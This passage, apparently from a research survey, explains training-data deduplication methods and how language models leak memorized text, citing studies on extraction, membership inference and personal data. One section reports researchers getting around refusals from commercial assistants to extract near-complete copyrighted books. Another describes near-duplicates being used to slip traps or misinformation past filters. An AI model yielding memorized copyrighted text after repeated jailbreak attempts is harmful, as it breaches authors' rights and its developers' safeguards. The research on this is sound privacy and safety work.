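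Sorting puts suffixes that begin the same way next to each other, so a single pass down the list finds every repeat. In the example, "ana" and "anana" are neighbours that share three letters, so "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2. Lee and colleagues looked for neighbours that shared at least fifty tokens and deleted the shared string from one of the two places. The running time grows only in proportion to the amount of text, but the array takes up a lot of space. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, needed 45 terabytes for the suffix array of a 9-terabyte collection, and split it into 32 parts so that each would fit in memory.

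Exact substring matching removes a repeated paragraph without deleting the documents around it. In C4, it removed more text than deleting near-duplicate documents did. But it requires an unbroken match. If two copies of a 100-token passage differ only at the 34th and 67th tokens, their longest shared string is 33 tokens, which is too short to count as a match, so both copies stay in the data.

### MinHash for near-duplicates

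Most developers look for near-duplicate documents with MinHash. It estimates the Jaccard index of two documents, s, which is the share of their distinct word strings that occur in both, without comparing the whole documents. A hash function assigns each string an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every string in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the documents' minimums match only if that string occurs in both, so they match with probability s. Each additional hash function repeats the test.

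The software then divides these minima into b groups, called bands, of r minima each. It treats two documents as likely duplicates if they agree on every minimum in at least one band. It can find such documents by grouping them by the contents of each band, without going through all the pairs. The probability of detecting a pair follows in three steps:

- The documents agree on all r minima in a given band with probability sʳ.
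- They fail to match in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.
- They match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) deduplicated a large web corpus, FineWeb, using 14 bands of 8 minima calculated from five-word strings. A pair with s = 0.75 matches in any one band with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, and in at least one of the 14 with probability 1 − 0.90¹⁴, or about 77%. A pair with s = 0.5 matches in any one band only 0.4% of the time, and its chance of detection is about 5%. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cut-off.

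| Jaccard index | Detected with 14 bands of 8 | Detected with 450 bands of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

The sharper cut-off requires 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues thought the computing and storage saved by using 112 justified more errors near the threshold. Using very few hashes does seem to cause harm. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier web corpus built with 9,000 hashes, reports that using ten, as in The Pile, removed fewer duplicates and led to worse models.

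The length of the word strings also affects what counts as a near-duplicate. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports that the SlimPajama corpus was deduplicated using 13-word strings and a cut-off of 0.8. In a 100-word text, changing one word near the middle alters 13 of the 88 strings and lowers the index to 0.74, which is below the cut-off. With five-word strings, the index would still be 0.90. A 1,000-word document could have about eight scattered word changes before it fell below 0.8 with 13-word strings, and about 22 with five-word strings.

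Since MinHash only estimates similarity, some developers check the pairs it finds. Lee and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, and treated the pair as duplicates only if the count was less than a fifth of the longer document's length. Like Penedo and colleagues, they then grouped matching documents into clusters. If documents A and B both match C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. Penedo and colleagues kept one random document from each cluster.

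### Copies in separate parts of a corpus

The detection formula applies only if the software processes both documents together. Standard MinHash software ran out of memory on a corpus of more than a trillion tokens, so the SlimPajama team wrote its own to search across all sources at once. Many developers instead split a corpus into parts, called shards, and remove duplicates within each. If documents are assigned at random to 16 shards, two copies of a document have only a 1 in 16 chance of landing in the same one.

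*DataComp-LM* (2024) measured how many duplicates remain in finished datasets by running MinHash on each dataset as a whole. In a reproduction of RefinedWeb that its builders had deduplicated in 16 shards, 45% of the documents could still be removed as duplicates. The same check found none in the official RefinedWeb release. Datasets cleaned with a Bloom filter also contained many near-duplicates. Calling a corpus "deduplicated" is therefore not very informative unless developers also give the method and the number of shards.

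### Embedding clusters for semantic duplicates

Word matching misses semantic duplicates. To find them, software uses a trained model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then sorts the embeddings into clusters, compares documents only within each cluster, and deletes one of any two whose embeddings are closer than a chosen cut-off. Dividing a billion documents into 100,000 equal clusters reduces the number of comparisons from 5 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹², but misses pairs that fall into different clusters.

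Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, cite work in which removing documents with similar embeddings made the training of smaller language models up to 15% more efficient. This method takes more computation than word matching, because a model has to process every document. The cut-off is also harder to choose. Two independent reports of the same football match may have embeddings as similar as those of a text and its paraphrase, yet each report may contain facts the other lacks.

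### What removal did to memorization

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of removing duplicates by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4. The table shows how much of the text the models generated without a prompt was copied from the training data in strings of at least fifty tokens.

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
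| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Removing duplicates reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one epoch and 6 to 9 after two. Each figure comes from a single model, so the difference between the two removal methods is much less certain than the overall drop. Some memorization of duplicated text remained. When Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of a document, even those trained on deduplicated data copied the continuation more often if the document had duplicates in the original C4 than if it was unique.

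Carlini and colleagues ran the prefix test on the same three models and sorted the passages by how many copies the original C4 contained. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, deleting repeated strings lowered the share the model memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. Above about 100 copies, removal made no difference, and passages with at least 408 copies were more likely to be extractable than those with fewer. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to copies the search missed, since no method that scales to hundreds of gigabytes finds every duplicate. Text with hundreds of exact copies probably also has many near-duplicates, so removal worked least well on the passages most likely to be memorized.

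Deduplication reduced memorization much less in the Pythia models. Their developers trained one set of models on The Pile and another on a deduplicated version. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested both sets with 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations. The largest model trained on the original data had memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, and the models trained on deduplicated data had memorized only slightly less of theirs.

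Biderman and colleagues suggest that the length of training may have offset the benefit of deduplication. Both sets of models trained on the same number of tokens, equal to 1.5 epochs of the deduplicated dataset, so the models trained on that dataset repeated half of its text. Lee and colleagues instead trained for about two epochs on each version of C4, so their models trained on less text in total when the dataset was smaller. Coarse matching is another likely reason. Pythia's developers used MinHash on whole documents, which doesn't remove passages that recur in otherwise different documents.

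Nasr and colleagues found that the deduplicated Pythia models copied slightly more than the original models. They generated a billion tokens from each model, using five-token snippets of Wikipedia as prompts, and measured the share of tokens in copied strings at least fifty tokens long. The share was 0.578% for the deduplicated 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.453% for the original. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, it was 0.596% and 0.548%. At each size, the deduplicated model copied only about 3% more distinct strings, so it mainly copied more often, rather than from a much wider range of text.

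The two Pythia results are compatible because the tests measure different things. In the prefix test, a memorized passage counts once for every copy in the dataset. Deleting the extra copies therefore lowers the share of the dataset that counts as memorized, even if the model can still reproduce the passage. Nasr and colleagues' test measures how often memorized text appears in the model's output. That frequency doesn't automatically fall when the dataset contains fewer copies.

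Comparisons between model families suggest that thorough deduplication can greatly reduce memorization, although they cannot isolate its effect. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, 1.44% of the output of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama was copied text, compared with 0.07% for Falcon 7B. About half of RedPajama consisted of duplicates, while Falcon's developers had removed both near-duplicate documents and repeated strings. However, Nasr and colleagues had only part of Falcon's training data to check against, so they would have missed some copied text. Carlini and colleagues found that the 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorized less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. OPT's developers had deduplicated their data but had also left out parts of The Pile, and either change could explain the difference.

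### How much an altered copy adds

Near-duplicates matter for memorization because a model can combine what it learns from several imperfect copies. Shilov and colleagues, who call this mosaic memory, measured how much an altered copy adds to memorization compared with an exact one. They used a language model to write 200 passages of 100 tokens each, then inserted a random half into a collection of 100 public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes, such as ten tokens replaced at random positions. They trained existing models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on the books for one epoch.

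The researchers measured memorization with membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. They scored each passage using the model's prediction error and calculated how often an inserted passage scored better than one they had left out. This measure, known as the AUC, is 0.5 when the scores do no better than chance and 1 when they separate the two groups perfectly. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, the main model they tested, the AUC was 0.61 for a single copy and 0.96 for ten exact copies.

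The next step was to express the effect of altered copies as a number of exact ones. Shilov and colleagues trained further models on one to ten exact copies of each passage and looked for the number that gave the same AUC as the altered set. In one run with ten tokens replaced, one original and nine altered copies were worth 6.36 exact copies. The value of each altered copy, ρ, is

ρ = (6.36 − 1) / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.60

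The calculation subtracts 1 from both numbers because one of the ten copies was the original. A ρ of 1 means that an altered copy adds as much as an exact one, and 0 means that it adds nothing. These are the averages over five runs:

| Tokens replaced out of 100 | Value of each altered copy (ρ) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

Shilov and colleagues summarize the effect of a near-duplicate on memorization as up to 0.8 times that of an exact copy, although a copy with one changed token exceeded that figure. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced together add more than one exact copy. Results were similar for models from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and for different sizes of GPT-Neo. They also changed little with the membership inference method or the learning rate, although a higher learning rate raised the AUC considerably.

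Inserting extra tokens lowered a copy's value less than changing the order did. When Shilov and colleagues split a passage into 20-token pieces and put ten random tokens between them, each copy still had a value of 0.70. Part of that value came from the pieces themselves, since scattering them separately through the books gave 0.48. Reversing the order of just 10% of the token pairs in a passage lowered the value to about 0.53. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that models learn to give little weight to the inserted tokens when predicting the next one.

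Membership inference can succeed long before a model can recite a passage, so these values don't directly measure the risk of recitation. Shilov and colleagues also gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first half of each passage and compared its continuation with the real one, using a score from 0 to 1 for shared wording. The average was 0.06 after a single copy, 0.17 after one original and nine copies with ten changed tokens, and 0.31 after ten exact copies. The altered copies helped the model reproduce the text, but its continuations were still far from verbatim on average. Bordt and Pawelczyk provide stronger evidence that near-duplicates can lead to recitation, because they found that a model could complete most of the passages it had seen only in altered form during training.

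### Wording matters more than meaning

Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases of a passage are much less effective than exact copies at making a model memorize it, which suggests that memorization depends on wording and not only on content. They had three language models rewrite the inserted passages, and the rewritten versions had between 0.13 and 0.34 of the effect of an exact copy. The effect was larger for models that kept more of the original wording. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared the most four-token strings with the originals, and Llama 3 8B's shared the fewest.

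Copies that kept more of the wording had higher values, even when they made less sense. A copy with 15 of its 100 tokens replaced at random had a value of 0.43, higher than that of any paraphrase. Choosing replacements that fitted the sentence raised the value only a little, from 0.54 to 0.65 when ten tokens were replaced.

Shilov and colleagues caution that the balance might be different in larger models or in models trained from scratch on such data. The experiment also tested memory for a specific passage, so it would not have detected whether a model could learn a fact equally well from a paraphrase. Still, the result suggests that developers trying to prevent recitation would gain more from a stricter search for shared wording than from a search for shared meaning.

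### What the filters leave behind

Shilov and colleagues measured how common near-duplicates are in SlimPajama, a training dataset whose builders had already used MinHash to cut RedPajama by almost half. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times, mostly because documents that differ overall can share passages. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the corpus for similar sequences, and scaled the counts up to the whole corpus. They measured similarity by the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other.

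On average, each sequence had about 4,000 additional copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting repeated 50-token strings would remove many of the closest ones, but about 2,500 copies within 20 edits would remain, and about 6,000 within 30. In the experiments, each copy at those distances counted as more than 0.3 of an exact copy. If that ratio held for large numbers, 2,500 of them would be equivalent to at least 750 exact copies, but the experiments used at most ten copies.

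These counts describe text that was already heavily repeated, such as a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ in little more than the name and a few details. Shilov and colleagues did not expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many near-duplicates, and they did not measure how often private text does. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier study of copyright, found a more moderate pattern across all the repeated sequences in The Pile. Almost 30% of them had at least one other copy that differed by four tokens or fewer, and 10% had as many of these near-duplicates as exact copies.

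Imperial College London, where the researchers work, applied the findings to confidential information in chatbot conversations in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026). In the article's example, members of a team ask a chatbot to improve an email, rewrite slides and draft talking points about the same project. Each request would pass current filters, but a model trained on the conversations could memorize what they have in common. This is plausible if the requests contain the same sentences. However, the article also says that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies, which the low values for paraphrases contradict. Requests that described the project in different words would add much less to memorization.

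Authors can also use near-duplicates to get past filters. The 2024 study proposed this for copyright traps, invented passages that an author hides in published work to test later whether a developer trained on it. Earlier traps needed up to 1,000 exact repetitions, which a filter would easily remove. With four tokens changed in each of ten copies, the test's AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and spacing the changes evenly was enough to avoid the usual 50-token filter. The 2026 study points out that someone could use the same technique to make models memorize misinformation.

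### The costs of stricter removal

Developers could remove more near-duplicates by lowering the 50-token threshold, but shorter strings are more likely to be ordinary phrases, and deleting them can leave gaps in otherwise useful documents. Even a 20-token threshold would leave thousands of altered copies of the sequences that Shilov and colleagues studied, each adding at least 20% as much to memorization as an exact copy. Searching a whole corpus by number of edits would find more of them but take much more computing. Lee and colleagues also point out that removing repeated strings could leave content in the data without its attribution, because credits and source notes often recur across documents.

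Penedo and colleagues found that wider removal can also make a model less capable. They started with 96 web crawls, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They first removed near-duplicates across all the crawls, working from newest to oldest. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a sample of what remained scored little better on standard tests than one trained on data with the duplicates left in. When they removed duplicates only within each crawl, 20 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on a sample of the same size scored clearly higher, matching one trained on the RefinedWeb dataset.

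To find out why, they examined a crawl from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens of that crawl that remained after removing duplicates across all crawls, and another on 171 billion tokens of the deleted text, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

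The order of processing explains the difference. A page from 2013 was kept only if no later crawl contained a copy, and pages that disappear quickly are probably worse on average than those that stay online for years. The better pages remained in the corpus as copies from later crawls, but each now counted only once, the same as a page of keywords found in only one crawl, so removing duplicates raised the share of poor text.

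Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing copies from huge clusters, which can contain hundreds of thousands of documents. They suggest that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 documents may do more harm than good. They also tried lighter methods across all the crawls, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line. These methods removed 71.5% to 85% of the remaining tokens, and all of them produced worse models than deduplicating within each crawl alone.

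These tests measured general ability, not memorization, and they used samples of 350 billion tokens. A page that occurs in all 96 crawls would appear fewer than two times on average in such a sample, but could appear 96 times in the full 20 trillion tokens. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model could reproduce thousands of tokens from some book excerpts after training on 16 copies of each, though its corpus was much smaller, so the copies were closer together. The setting that gave the best test scores may therefore leave enough copies of long-lived pages for a large model to memorize some of them.

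### Current practice in open corpora

Recent open projects combine several methods. Ettinger and colleagues used three stages for Olmo 3. They first removed exact copies by hashing, then ran MinHash in 32 shards and checked the Jaccard index of the pairs it found. Finally, they removed repeated passages with a version of the suffix array method that tolerates small differences. This last stage addresses the weakness that Shilov and colleagues identified in exact 50-token matching, but no one has published a comparison showing how much it reduces memorization. In *Blu-WERP*'s tests, MinHash combined with a Bloom filter scored higher than MinHash alone.

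Some developers now use the number of copies as a sign of quality. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a 41-billion-token corpus of European Portuguese. Its builders ran MinHash within each source collection and kept one document per cluster. They gave each document a weight that rises with the size of its cluster, up to a limit for very large clusters, which are usually spam or page templates. Developers can use these weights to repeat documents in training, which the builders call rehydration. They can also keep all the duplicates, labelled by cluster.

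Rehydration restores some of the preference for long-lived pages that Penedo and colleagues found useful, but it also brings back repeated exposure to the same text. If a developer repeats a document five times because five sites had copied it, the model trains on five identical copies, which add more to memorization than the slightly different originals would have. Weighting by cluster size also repeats a leaked list of home addresses that several sites have reposted, just as it repeats a widely shared encyclopedia article.

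## How memorized text leaks from a trained model

Memorized text can leak in four ways, which differ mainly in what a user or attacker must already have. Spontaneous reproduction requires nothing in advance. A user makes an ordinary request, and the answer contains a passage of training text. Extraction is deliberate and usually requires either the opening words of the passage or the means to generate and sort through a large amount of output. Membership inference requires the whole text, because it reveals only whether the model trained on that text. That fact alone can be sensitive if, for example, the training data came from a debt adviser's files. In the disclosure of personal details, someone who knows little more than a person's name obtains that person's phone number or email address.

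### Reproduction in ordinary use

Most memorization tests begin with text from the training data, so they measure what a model can reproduce, not what its users are likely to see. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured both on the same three base models (models without post-training), whose developers have published all the training data: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further on mostly Danish text; and Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters. They tested DFM Decoder against both its English and its Danish data, which made four pairs of model and corpus. For each pair, they collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each of five settings and searched the entire corpus for matching strings.

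| What the model received | Outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text |
| --- | --- |
| Only the marker that opens a document | 1.9% to 41.4% |
| One common word, such as "The" | 10.9% (Comma) |
| An everyday sentence written by a volunteer | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence from an unseen source close to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |

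In the two tests that used sentences as prompts, the researchers first removed every sentence that occurred in the training data. The models responded to an everyday sentence with a long training passage less than 1% of the time, and to a sentence on a subject close to the training data up to 2.8% of the time. The risk increases with repeated requests. When the models produced ten outputs for each prompt, at least one output contained a long training passage for 3.3% to 7.2% of the everyday sentences and 10.7% to 16.2% of the closer ones.

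Without a prompt, the models reproduced more long passages than they did in the prefix test in three of the four pairs. The exception was DFM Decoder on its English data, because without a prompt it mostly wrote Danish. Barmina and colleagues express the comparison as a propensity score:

propensity = rate without training text in the prompt / (that rate + rate in the prefix test)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For Olmo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82, while scores for the sentence prompts ranged from 0.035 to 0.22. The score is relative, so a model that rarely reproduces anything can have the same score as one that does so constantly.

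Most of the text the models produced without a prompt was boilerplate. About half of Comma's long matches were licences and code, and 72 of the 100 Olmo 3 outputs the researchers inspected were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder produced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers. Everyday sentences sometimes led into Bible passages, and academic sentences into the licence notices of open-access journals.

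These long passages usually had many copies. The median number of occurrences, counted by their first 50 tokens, ranged from 10 to 149 in Comma's corpus and from 18 to 71 in Olmo 3's. In the much smaller Danish corpus, it was 4 or 5. But Comma also reproduced passages that occur only once in its corpus. Barmina and colleagues found such passages in 6.6% of its unprompted outputs, compared with 5.1% in the prefix test. Their search counted only exact copies, so some of these passages may have many near-duplicates, which is likely for code and newspaper notices.

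In the prefix test, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs continued the document the prompt came from. Most of the long matches with training text came from other documents, so a test that compares each output with a single expected continuation would have missed them.

Barmina and colleagues did not test chat assistants, which respond to prompts differently. They also left out requests that name a book or author without quoting the text, which are common in real use. They do summarize an earlier study of assistants by Aerni and colleagues, which found that up to 15% of the output in response to harmless requests overlapped with a large snapshot of the web. That study counted any shared string of at least 50 characters, about nine words, so the figure includes many common phrases as well as memorized text.

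### Membership inference

Developers and outsiders can test whether a text was in a model's training data, but the test's reliability depends heavily on how often the model trained on that text. Kandpal and colleagues studied a two-stage attack in which an outsider generates a large amount of text from a model and then tries to pick out the parts copied from the training data. They tested three scores for the second stage. Each compares the probability the model assigns to a string with a rough measure of how easy the string is to predict in general, such as another model's error on it or how well it compresses.

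For strings with many copies, the best AUC was 0.90, far above the 0.5 expected by chance. For strings that occurred once, all three scores were close to chance overall, but the tests could still detect a small group of them. With only 0.1% of new strings flagged by mistake, the best score detected 10% of the single-copy strings, a hundred times the rate expected by chance, and 60% of those with many copies.

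Even so, most of the strings such a test flags would be false alarms. About one in 1,000 of the 100-character strings the model generated was a copy, so a million strings would include about 1,000 copies. The test would wrongly flag about 1,000 new strings. If every copy came from text that occurred once, the test would find 100 of them, and only one flag in eleven would be correct. If they all came from heavily duplicated text, it would find 600, and three flags in eight would be correct.

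Kandpal and colleagues ran the attack on two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4. The one trained on deduplicated data reproduced about 20 times fewer training strings. Two of the three scores used to recognize those strings were also considerably less accurate on its output, but the score that uses a second model for comparison worked almost as well as it had on the other model's output.

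The near-chance results left open whether text seen once leaves almost no trace, or whether the tests were too weak to detect it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed this with a much more expensive test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them train on any given text. The tester then checks which group the target model resembles, using each model's prediction error on the text, or loss:

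score(x) = P(target's loss on x | models trained with x) / P(target's loss on x | models trained without x)

A score above 1 suggests that the target model trained on the text x. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of C4. After one epoch on a standard amount of data for each model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend as models grew. So text seen once leaves a trace, but even one of the strongest known tests detects it unreliably.

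Repetition made detection easier even when the total amount of training stayed the same. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over a dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. Longer passages and those seen late in training were also easier to detect.

These results cast doubt on some earlier claims of success. Several studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8 for tests that need less computation, but they compared older text from the training data with text published after training ended. A test can succeed on that comparison by recognizing the newer text from its subject or style. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in the Hubble models by choosing at random which texts to insert, so the models are a sound benchmark for membership tests.

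A verdict on whether a single text was in the training data is less reliable than average results suggest. Hayes and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data could reverse the verdict on many passages. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's flags went from almost always right to much less reliable when the target model had been trained in ways that limit overfitting and few of the candidate texts were in its data. It recommends using LiRA's scores to rank texts by risk.

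Detecting that a text was in the training data is very different from extracting it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages with the highest membership test scores for one model, of which 713 were in its training data. The easiest of these to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing on any one try, so an attacker would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it. Membership tests are therefore a poor guide to which passages a model might reproduce. They are also mainly useful to developers and researchers, since an outsider cannot train a hundred versions of a commercial model for comparison.

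### Extraction from assistants and of whole books

Chat assistants usually answer a prompt instead of continuing its text, so the ordinary prefix test works poorly on them. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that this behavior gave little protection against leaks. An unusual, repetitive request made the version of ChatGPT then in use stop behaving like an assistant and produce training text. They counted only strings of at least fifty tokens that appeared word for word in a large collection of text likely to have been in the training data. The longest was just over 4,000 characters.

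Later work examined whole books rather than scattered strings. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with publicly downloadable parameters on 200 books. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that chance was at least 0.1%, and reported the share of the book that these passages covered.

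Most models had memorized little of most books, but the amount varied so much between books that an average is misleading. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet this model had memorized almost all of *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, the model had at least a 50% chance of producing the next 50 tokens. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the memorized share was below 0.4% under each of the stricter cut-offs the researchers compared, the lowest of which was a 1% chance of producing the text.

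Testers prompt the model with new text from the book for each passage, so a high share of extractable passages does not guarantee that someone could obtain the book as a continuous text. Cooper and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and letting it continue from its own output, adding chapter headings where it would otherwise have stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which they describe as an extreme case.

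Commercial assistants are harder to test because outsiders cannot see the probabilities and because developers add refusals and output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four assistants on thirteen books in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening, asked for the continuation and, if this worked, kept asking for more without supplying more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. For *Harry Potter*, getting around their safeguards took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter*.

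| Assistant | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the assistants by risk, because the settings differed. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it is hard to tell how much of the rest it had memorized. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10% or less of the book for most combinations of book and assistant, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four assistants had been trained, and none could continue it.

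### How far popularity stands in for copies

The most heavily memorized books are often famous, which suggests that they have many copies in the training data. The evidence for this is strongest for short passages. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both regions contain well-known quotations, which the researchers confirmed are widely copied online. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole in-copyright books. The only parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* it could reproduce were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

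A model that memorizes an entire novel was probably trained on the full text many times, since quotations don't cover every page. The repeats could come from several editions, pirated scans, or training on the book collection for several epochs. A book's fame by itself seems to add little, since the Hubble models memorized popular and obscure books about equally when the training data contained equal numbers of copies.

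A book's popularity also does not predict how much of it a particular model has memorized. With 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues could extract 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B, which are of similar size. The book is equally famous in each case, so the difference must come from the models and how their developers trained them. The Llama model may have trained on more copies, or the other two may have trained only on excerpts.

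Ahmed and colleagues mostly selected books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, so their results do not indicate how much of an average book a commercial assistant could reproduce. *The Duchess War*, a romance novel far less famous than the others, was the only book from before the models' training cut-offs that none of the four models could continue. This single case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with more famous books being memorized more. Fame can help researchers choose which books to test first, but only a search of the training data can show how many copies of a book a model was trained on.

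### Personal details

A model can give someone's correct email address without having memorized it. Given the name Maria Lindqvist, for example, it could reasonably guess an address that joins her first and last names at a popular email provider. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined how many apparent leaks are such guesses. They tested three multilingual models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, on names, email addresses and phone numbers taken from web text in the models' training data, in 32 languages.

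They measured how much of the answer the prompt already gave away:

overlap = longest string shared by the prompt and the target / length of the target

For example, if the prompt contains a ten-digit fax number and the target is a phone number that differs only in the last digit, the overlap is 0.9.

When prompted with the 100 tokens that preceded each email address or phone number in the training data, the largest model produced 1.08% of the addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers correctly. The overlap between prompt and answer averaged 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When overlap was below average, the model gave almost no correct answers in any language. The researchers read through the correct phone numbers and found that many of the prompts already contained nearly all the digits, often in a fax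 number or a neighbouring extension.

Prompts that gave a person's name or other details in a new sentence succeeded even less often. The largest model gave the right email address for 0.06% of them and almost never gave the right phone number. About 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail, mostly in standard formats based on the person's name. Eight membership tests on passages containing email addresses did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60.

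The best evidence that these were guesses is that the probability the model gave to a correct answer rose with overlap in much the same way whether or not the address or number was in its training data. A correct answer to a high-overlap prompt is therefore not evidence of memorization. The model may still have memorized some of the high-overlap details, since a test that excludes them can't rule this out. A correct guess still discloses the person's information, but removing duplicates from the training data would do little to prevent it.

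Luo and colleagues describe leakage without any cues as negligible, but their figures only partly support this. When they asked the models for lists of addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone, fewer than 1% of the results were real, but the largest model's output still included 2,074 real phone numbers. Many of the addresses in this test were generic, such as those of customer service desks, so the phone numbers may have been mostly public too. Even so, anyone could have obtained them without knowing whom they belonged to.

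Luo and colleagues' results also come from fairly small models and cover only pretraining on web text. Borkar and colleagues' results for emails suggest that these findings don't carry over to fine-tuning on private messages. Luo and colleagues also didn't sort personal details by number of copies, but they cite a 2023 study by Lukas and colleagues, which found that leakage of personal data grows with duplication and model size. A phone number that appears in hundreds of documents could therefore be at much higher risk than Luo and colleagues' averages suggest.

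### Memories that reappear

A passage that a model cannot reproduce now may become extractable later. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) tracked passages that apparently occurred only once, early in the training of two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. It excluded text that is easy to compress, such as lists of numbers. The researchers gave successive snapshots of each model the first 32 tokens of a passage, then counted the changes needed to turn the next 64 tokens it generated into the original text.

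The models never memorized the great majority of passages. For the rest, the number of errors rose and fell from one snapshot to the next without an overall trend, and the models recovered passages about as often as they lost them. Pythia could not reproduce some passages at step 10,000 but produced them in close to their original form by step 19,000. Small random changes to the model's parameters also brought back some passages. Duan and colleagues conclude that later training can act like random noise, temporarily hiding a memory without erasing it.

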